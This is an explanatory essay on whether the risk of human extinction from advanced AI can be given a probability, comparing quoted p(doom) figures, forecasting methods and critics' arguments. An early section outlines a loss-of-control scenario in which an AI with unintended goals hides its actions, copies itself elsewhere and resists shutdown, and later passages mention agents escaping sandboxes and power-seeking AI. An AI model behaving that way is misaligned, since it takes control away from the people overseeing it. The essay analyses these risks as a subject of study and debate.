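# Should the risk of human extinction from advanced AI be given a probability, or is it idle speculation?

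## What is being estimated and what is in dispute

People who build artificial intelligence have for years asked one another how likely it is to kill everyone. Few outsiders paid attention until September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people in his industry sincerely fear human extinction before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed him. In his reply, which Axios printed in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

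Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and much of the argument that followed was about Hubinger's percentage. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, said she was shocked, and suspected that some of it was marketing by companies about to sell shares. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected only to the number, not to warning people. Later that month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized a similar figure from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, as "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

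People disagree about how large the risk is and whether a percentage is a sensible way to express it. Part of the trouble is that AI researchers and the public hear the same percentage differently. Axios observed that among researchers, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To everyone else it sounds like a safety warning about an aeroplane. Hinton wants people to hear it that way, and told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

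### How AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Hubinger did not explain in detail how everyone would die. He called the risk from present models low, according to a BBC report that GDN Online reprinted. He worries about AI that uses its own abilities to build a smarter successor, which he said "is happening faster than we thought", according to the British radio station Gaydio. Other people have described in more detail how AI could cause extinction.

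An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the ways such a catastrophe could happen by who or what would be responsible.

Loss of control gets the most attention. In this scenario, a company trains a system that plans, writes software and does research better than the company's staff. Training shapes the system's goals only indirectly, so they may differ from what the company wanted, and people may not notice while the system is still weak. Whatever its goals, the system is more likely to achieve them if it stays switched on and has money and computers, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton says that AI "may derive subgoals that cause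 it to want to get rid of people". If the system is capable enough, people fail to stop it. A sceptic can reject the argument at any of these steps.

An AI system that follows instructions can still be deliberately misused. Someone might ask it for help making a biological weapon or attacking the power grid, and it could supply expertise that used to require a team of specialists.

People could also lose control to AI slowly, without any attack. Companies and governments would hand over work, and later decisions, because AI does them better or more cheaply. People would lose income, skill and bargaining power until they could no longer take the decisions back. If everybody were still alive at that point, this would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction, so a person can consistently give a high probability to one and a low probability to the other. Paul Christiano, a former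 head of alignment at OpenAI, expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it", but he says only that "most people could die" in that case.

### What a quoted figure refers to

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

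Estimates also differ in the period they cover. In an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a contributor called Isaac urged readers to stop using the term "P(doom)" altogether. He pointed out that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Commenters added that the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates run to 2100, while most current talk is about the next ten years or less. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end, and that whatever replaces them will be hard to align, could sensibly give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

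A figure may also be conditional. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, her probability of extinction by 2040 is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. If a journalist asks for her p(doom), she can honestly answer "25%" or "10%", depending on whether she thinks the question assumes that superintelligence is built. Two people who agree about the technology will also report different numbers if only one of them expects governments to step in.

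The same person can give two different estimates. In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he arrived at 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of everybody he knew.

Geoffrey Hinton is a useful case because he has given so many figures. In a broadcast interview, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "take over" and called it a "wild guess", as Fortune reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In a discussion that Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. On September 9, 2026, he told the BBC that 10% within ten years seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, though nobody knows how to make a proper one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), along with his account of how his time frame had shrunk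 from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps ten or less. If the percentage stays the same while the time frame shortens, the risk per year is much higher.

In the same interview, Hinton called it silly to say that the chance was only 1%. Six weeks later, the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Either he had cut his estimate tenfold or he was answering a different question, and a headline is weak evidence for deciding which.

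One of the figures cited most often in the press comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave it at a conference in Washington that Axios covered in *Amodei on AI* (2025).

| Who | Wording | Outcome and deadline | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "99.99%" | "Doom", undefined; no deadline | Undated; in the press September 2026 | Axios |
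| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Undefined; no deadline | September 17, 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "as high as 20%" (the reporter's words) | "Doom", undefined; no deadline | Undated; in the press September 2025 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" | AI takeover; no deadline | April 2025 | Fortune |
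| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is a not unreasonable estimate (paraphrase) | Death of all humans; ten years | September 9, 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "a 1% chance it will destroy us" | Destruction of humanity; no deadline | October 21, 2026 | Alpañés |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | ">10% within the next decade" | Death of all humans; ten years | September 8, 2026 | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined; no deadline | Undated; in the press September 2026 | Axios |

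Only Hubinger, and Hinton in agreeing with him, fixed both an outcome and a deadline. Ranking the rest from most to least worried is a bit like ranking people by the answers they gave to different exam questions. (Surveys and forecasting tournaments at least put the same written question to everyone.)

News outlets gave Amodei's 25% different meanings. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". Those figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, so either "really, really badly" includes a wide range of outcomes or he was speaking loosely. Axios quoted him accurately but defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*,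 took the phrase to include existential risks, threats to "societal systems" and serious misuse of AI. Windows Central turned it into "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". Amodei did not mention extinction in the remarks they quoted.

Hinton's figure for the probability of AI taking over has also been reported as the probability of AI causing human extinction. 凤凰网 attributed Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon.

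### What kind of probability this is

AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency to base a probability on. A p(doom) figure is instead a credence, which is a probability understood as a person's degree of belief.

Forecasters usually try to base a credence on past cases. They pick a set of these cases, called a reference class, and look up the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. An insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old driver can use data on millions of drivers that age. With AI, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of class. No past technology has killed everybody, though nobody would be alive to record it if one had. If the class is encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, the record is much grimmer. Gold complains that forecasters of AI extinction have nothing like the evidence epidemiologists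 had during Covid, when they could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks.

The kind of uncertainty the number expresses also matters. The chance of rolling a seven on a fair ten-sided die is 10%, and this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the process itself. Someone who has no idea whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a seven should also say 10%, but her uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Computing the digit would move her to 0% or 100%. Much of the uncertainty about AI looks epistemic. Whether known training methods would give a superintelligence the intended goals is largely a fact about those methods that nobody has worked out yet. A researcher whose careful model gives one in ten and a researcher who has very little idea but doesn't want to say zero may both write "10%".

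The usual check on a forecaster's credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occur. To grade individual forecasts, researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Two are standard. With p for the stated probability, and x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

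- Brier score: (p − x)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both when they are written this way. Suppose one forecaster always says 10%, another always says 1%, and the events they are forecasting happen one time in ten.

| Forecast and rule | Penalty if the event doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens | Average over 100 events, 10 of which happen |
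|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, Brier | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.090 |
| 1%, Brier | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.098 |
| 10%, logarithmic | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 1%, logarithmic | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |

Over a hundred events, the 10% forecaster scores better under either rule. After a single event that fails to happen, the 1% forecaster scores better, even though her judgment was off. Human extinction is a single event, so if everyone is alive in September 2036, a person who said 1% will score better than Hubinger, whichever of them had the better reasons. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The logarithmic rule also bears on the dispute because it gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens.

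### "Negligible" and "unjustifiable"

Critics of p(doom) tend to make two complaints together. One is that the probability of extinction is negligible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", though he treats AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks as worth debating. The other complaint is that nobody can justify any probability of extinction. Gold makes this complaint, writing that the published numbers are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", with no data or model to support them.

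These objections conflict. Calling a probability too low to discuss is itself an estimate, since it places the probability below some threshold, so Gold's objection applies to Lambert's "so low" as much as to Hubinger's 10%. Someone who thinks no number has any basis can't justify calling the risk small. Gold recognizes this and doesn't try; he accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain them without a percentage. Lambert and LeCun are less careful. Lambert calls estimating annihilation useless in the same paragraph in which he estimates it. LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says that any guess about p(doom) is a wild one, then offers a comparison with nuclear war.

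A critic can consistently say that the risk of extinction from AI is tiny and that they can't put a figure on it. People often know that a probability is tiny without being able to say what it is. Homeowners can't state the chance that a meteorite will come through the roof this afternoon, but they can rely on a very long record of such strikes being rare. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, so a critic who says "I can't give you a figure, but it is under one in a million" has to justify that limit by arguing about how AI might or might not cause extinction, as everybody else does.

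People who take the risk seriously also disagree about whether to give it a number. Some argue that estimates are needed because anyone who divides limited money and attention among pandemics, war and AI is already acting on some guess about how likely each of them is, and stating that guess lets other people criticise it. Others want to weigh the risk without a single number, either by using an imprecise probability (a range or set of probabilities) or by looking for policies that make sense across the whole range.

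Hinton has given percentages, but he sometimes sounds as if he belongs to the second group. He told the Guardian that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. His most confident claim, in the broadcast interview that Fortune reported, was that the probability of AI taking control is very likely between 1% and 99%. "Pretty much all the experts can agree on that," he said, although Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is outside that range.

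## The case that the scenarios are too unlikely to debate

Some critics think superintelligence scenarios, like alien invasions, are too unlikely to be worth debating. Someone could rank alien invasions by likelihood, perhaps putting a robot probe above a crewed fleet, and the ranking might even be correct. It would still be useless, because every entry is so improbable that nobody should plan for it. In these critics' view, arguing over whether AI would kill everyone with a virus or with drones, or whether the chance is 5% or 10%, makes a fantasy look like a research problem and draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

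### Mars, Seoul and science fiction

Andrew Ng made the best-known analogy for this view when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub shared in February 2015, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He repeated the line at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016). In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and thought sentience might take hundreds or thousands of years.

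Ng accepted that overpopulation could become a serious problem on a colonized Mars hundreds of years from now. He ignored evil AI in the meantime because the AI of his day was "still very limited", but that reason is weaker now. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Axios in September 2026 that AI models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has a commercial interest in saying so, but anyone who repeats Ng's argument today has to explain why dangerous AI is still centuries away. The point about sentience doesn't help the argument much either, since a system could make plans and resist shutdown whether or not it felt anything.

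Yann LeCun offers newer reasons. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames recent cases of AI agents going rogue on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to the Korean news site inews24, he argued that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

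Hubinger also calls the risk from present models low, so he and LeCun differ mainly about later ones. LeCun's exception for software is a problem for his argument, because AI is software, and a system that writes software well could help build its successor. His comparison with jets assumes that the world adopts proper standards, and he doesn't say how likely that is. The claim about gradual progress is more substantial and has a detailed defence in the philosophical literature.

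Other critics reject less than their headlines suggest. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, declined an interviewer's suggestion to call superintelligence absurd. He called it "a science-fiction term" and said that such talk does harm once it becomes the dominant discourse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but the scenario he rejects has everybody dead by 2030, so a reader could agree with him and still worry about extinction later.

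The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to be dismissive himself. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers describes his old objections as "layer-1 arguments", the sort that come to mind first and already have standard answers. He still has no settled view of the risk. But the case for a negligible probability has to rest on something better than one-liners, and there are better arguments available. (Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, have also tended to give low figures.)

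### Humans are hard to wipe out

Most species that ever lived are extinct, but hardly any died out because another species set out to kill them. People have wanted to get rid of rats for centuries and haven't managed it. Humans would be at least as hard to wipe out. More than eight billion of them live across every continent, they can eat almost anything, and a few are always in submarines or at polar stations.

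Killing everyone would be hard, even with nuclear weapons. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that using every existing warhead for that purpose would probably "fall far short of causing existential catastrophe". He draws this point from Toby Ord, who takes the risk of extinction seriously. So a rogue AI could crash markets, manipulate voters or fire some missiles without causing human extinction.

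The base rate depends on counting only deliberate extinctions, though. Humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to, by hunting them for food or clearing the land they lived on. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the most careful arguments for worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The AI he describes might kill people without hating them, because they were in its way or because it was indifferent to the food, water, air and energy that keep them alive. He also points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't "trying to not get cleaned up". Survivors of a war with a capable AI would face an opponent that was looking for them, as well as the cold and hunger that would follow a nuclear war.

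Comparisons between species don't settle the matter in either direction. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI. Human resilience does support a lower probability for extinction than for permanent loss of control.

Critics also point to failed prophecies. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own scenario, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong.

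A record of failed predictions can justify a low probability, but the length of the record limits how low. Suppose a hundred predictions of the end of the world have failed, and AI is number 101. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, estimates the chance of a first success after n failures as 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/102, or about 1%. To justify a probability of one in a million, a critic needs about a million failed predictions or an argument about AI itself.

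### Whether self-improvement would run away

Thorstad mainly disputes an argument about AI itself, the singularity hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1966. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three claims: AI systems improve their own general intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and it continues until they are far more intelligent than any human, typically by a factor of a hundred or more.

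The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea a simple equation in 2014:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. If the system does its own research, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I, and how fast the system improves then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

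| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Hyperbolic growth, reaching infinity on a finite date |
| Stays the same | Proportional to I | Exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | A straight line |

Bostrom's model assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

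Thorstad thinks the third row is closer to the truth. He argues that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence from other fields is against them because good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, only by adding more money and people as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

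A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Heat, cost and the size of atoms limit how far chips can improve. And intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

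These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes days or weeks, but weaker reasons to doubt growth that is merely very fast. If bottlenecks limit AI research to ten times its present speed, researchers still get through a decade of work in a year. Falling research productivity didn't stop Moore's law, because the industry kept adding researchers, and AI systems that do research would be a very large addition. Thorstad accepts that his point is about the output from a fixed amount of effort and doesn't limit how much effort AI could supply. Whether growth is linear also depends on the units. Each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same amount, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds.

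Thorstad held to his view in an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, but granted that other researchers have built models that support the opposite conclusion. He was impatient with people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI simply keeps improving until it matches humans. He said this was a different claim that needed a separate discussion.

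Thorstad is right about that, but the case for worry can be made without an intelligence explosion. Loss of control requires a system that can outplan the people trying to stop it, and such a system could arrive gradually. He gives no probability of catastrophe. He argues that without an explosion, those who worry about extinction have more to prove, because rivals and governments would have time to react, less powerful systems might be unable to kill everyone, and a distant danger is less urgent to work on now. Someone who accepts all of this should expect more warning and put less weight on a sudden takeover, but would need a further argument to conclude that the total risk is too low to be worth discussing.

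### Six steps that must all come true

Critics usually also argue that catastrophe would require a long chain of events, and that long chains are improbable. Carlsmith's report is the natural place to test this argument because he lists the steps and gives a probability for each.

He asked about catastrophe by 2070 from systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand how gaining power over people would serve those plans. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The right-hand columns show the results if a sceptic halves every percentage.

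| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Halved | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 40% | 13% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 32.5% | 0.85% |
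| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 20% | 0.17% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 47.5% | 0.08% |

Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. A reader who finds each step half as plausible would get about one in 1,250, which is roughly 64 times lower, even though no single halving looks extreme.

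He gave reasons for doubt at each point. Specialised tools might do the valuable work without planning anything. Ordinary testing might expose most unsafe systems before release, and companies that fear lawsuits would hesitate to release the rest. Early accidents might frighten governments into acting. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less serious than the end of human control. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith would need a much more detailed argument to show how hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons could take AI systems from causing that much damage to ending human control.

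Halving can raise the estimate just as easily. If a worried reader halves Carlsmith's doubts instead, so that 65% becomes 82.5% and 40% becomes 70%, the product is 29%. Carlsmith's own low and high settings gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Some of the halved probabilities are also hard to defend. Few people who have followed AI since 2021 would cut the first figure to 32.5%, and halving the last implies a better than even chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would not be a catastrophe. If the first two steps are certain, his other original numbers multiply to almost 10%. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

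Such calculations have a deeper problem, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if you divide it into enough stages. Covid closed most of the world's schools in 2020. A forecaster asked in 2018 whether a new virus would do this within a few years might have given 50% to a new virus infecting people, 40% to its spreading easily, 50% to its escaping the country where it began, 50% to its outrunning any vaccine, and 30% to governments shutting schools. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1.5%.

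An improbable event can happen, so the outcome alone doesn't prove her wrong. Her mistake is more likely to be in the last figure. Once a virus has spread everywhere and nobody has a vaccine, governments are frightened, and 30% is too low. She had estimated the final step as if the world were still as calm as it was in 2018. Carlsmith lists this failure to imagine the earlier steps as true among the biases that could affect his own estimate. Another is that people hesitate to assign 98% to anything, so each extra step lowers the product more than it should.

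Treating the steps as independent can produce a large error. Suppose six steps each look 40% likely when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. If they all depend entirely on one unknown fact, such as whether training can reliably give a powerful system the goals its developers want, then either all six happen or none do, and the chance is 40%. For AI, the steps are presumably partly dependent, because if safe systems are hard to build, failures will also be common and hard to correct.

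A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every step on his list occurring, and because he left out people who misuse AI deliberately. When he compressed his argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%, though he admits that he was already used to the longer version. He also concedes to the critics that some outcomes do have many preconditions, and that a forecaster who gives a single overall figure may be hiding them. So the fallacy is a reason to check how someone arrived at the numbers in a chain, but it doesn't by itself make the conclusion more likely.

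### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought people were multiplying such chains wrongly and that the correct method gives a much lower answer. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk to give a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. The questions assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control system causes a catastrophe.

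Bates then replaced the averages with the whole spread of answers. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why nobody has found alien civilizations. More than half of the products were below 3%, about one in twenty were 50% or higher, and Bates summarized the whole set as 1.6%.

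Low answers have so much influence because the answers are multiplied together and none can exceed 100%. If one answer is 5%, the product can be no higher than 5%, whatever the others are. If the spread of answers reflects real ignorance about the world, the risk is probably small, with some chance that it is very large.

The 1.6% also depends on which average Bates chose. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all n of them, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasters often use this method to pool opinions. But if a person has even chances of facing a 1% risk or a 50% risk, her chance of disaster is the ordinary average, 25.5%, while the geometric method gives about 9%. The ordinary average of Bates's 5,000 products was around 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

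Random picking also assumes that a person's answer at one step is unrelated to her answers at the others. Readers of the essay immediately objected to this. If an optimist gives 20% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%, their totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. Shuffling their answers together lowers the average to under 3%, though neither person has changed her mind. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the figure at the start of the exercise.

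The possibility of deliberate misuse also lowers the result. One of the six steps was that nobody intentionally gives the AI a catastrophic task, and respondents put the probability of that at 62.5% on average. Bates was estimating only the risk of accidents, so the calculation counts the other 37.5% as safe. Bates calls even a 1.6% risk "too high for comfort", so the essay doesn't support the view that the subject isn't worth debating.

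### When the reassuring argument might be wrong

Suppose that a critic has a much stronger argument than any of these, one that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why nobody should simply adopt that number. An argument can give only the probability of catastrophe if the argument itself is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

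P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a critic's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then (0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01), or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred thousand times the critic's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

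A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for one American collider put the risk of a certain kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using a chain of about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe that their planet has survived, however high the risk was.

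*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number can't be the whole probability, because the chance that a person made a mistake in reaching it is much higher.

Correcting an error can lower an estimate of one in a billion by at most one in a billion, but can raise it by much more. The objection that an error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated therefore applies to middling estimates, but not to one this small. The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that its method is wrong should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate substantially.

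The obvious worry is that this proves too much, since somebody could take any silly danger, say that the argument against it might be flawed, and arrive at a probability of one in ten thousand. Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning makes it too risky to drop a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. In the formula, P(X|not A) is minute for the pencil. The worked example assumed a value of 1%, and its result depended on that assumption. A flaw in an argument for safety also doesn't show that there is danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw they had found in the collider argument, the estimated risk came out lower than before.

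Alien invasion can be dismissed much as the pencil can. Nobody has detected any aliens, the distances are enormous, and the Earth has gone billions of years without an obvious visit. If each of these reasons has a 1% chance of being misguided, and they are independent, the chance that all three are misguided is one in a million. Even then, an invasion in this particular century would be a strange coincidence. Unlike aliens, advanced AI is something people are trying to build. Private investors put about $150 billion into AI in 2024, by Haimes's count, and several of the companies they fund say that superintelligence is their goal.

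The formula therefore makes it hard to defend putting AI catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose the estimate rests on Thorstad's case against runaway growth, with a 10% chance that the case is wrong and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then 0.5%, five thousand times the critic's estimate. To keep that estimate, the critic needs further arguments that would still work if AI did improve itself rapidly. The more common ones, that progress is gradual and that people will have time to react, would fail in that case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) skips this argument and answers that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny", but the critic disputes those claims.

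This argument makes little difference to a critic who says "probably under 1%". With the same 10% chance of a flaw and 5% risk if there is one, an estimate of 1% rises only to 1.4%. Whether people may ignore a probability of that size in their decisions is a separate question. The formula also lowers extremely high estimates of doom. If there is a 5% chance that the argument behind Yampolskiy's 99.99% is flawed, and a 10% risk if it is, his figure drops to about 95.5%.

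## The case that the probabilities have no sound basis

Ord and colleagues' formula can correct an overconfident estimate, but someone still has to estimate how likely catastrophe is if the reassuring argument is wrong, and no model can supply that number. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that every published p(doom) is a guess and that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures.

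They point out that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and the percentage itself wouldn't count as evidence. They know of only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: reasoning from past cases (induction), calculating from a theory of how something works (deduction), or asking people to trust her judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

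### Past cases

Car insurers can rely on induction from accident records. One set of records might give an estimate 20% higher than another, but insurers can tolerate that difference. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", discussed the possibility of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done by 2015. A forecaster could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

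Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is most of what a forecaster needs to know.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), uses an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek to show that a forecaster needs a reference class even if she is only reporting her own degree of belief. Before she can reach a number, she has to decide what kind of event AI extinction is. It could be a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the essay finds no principled way to choose among them.

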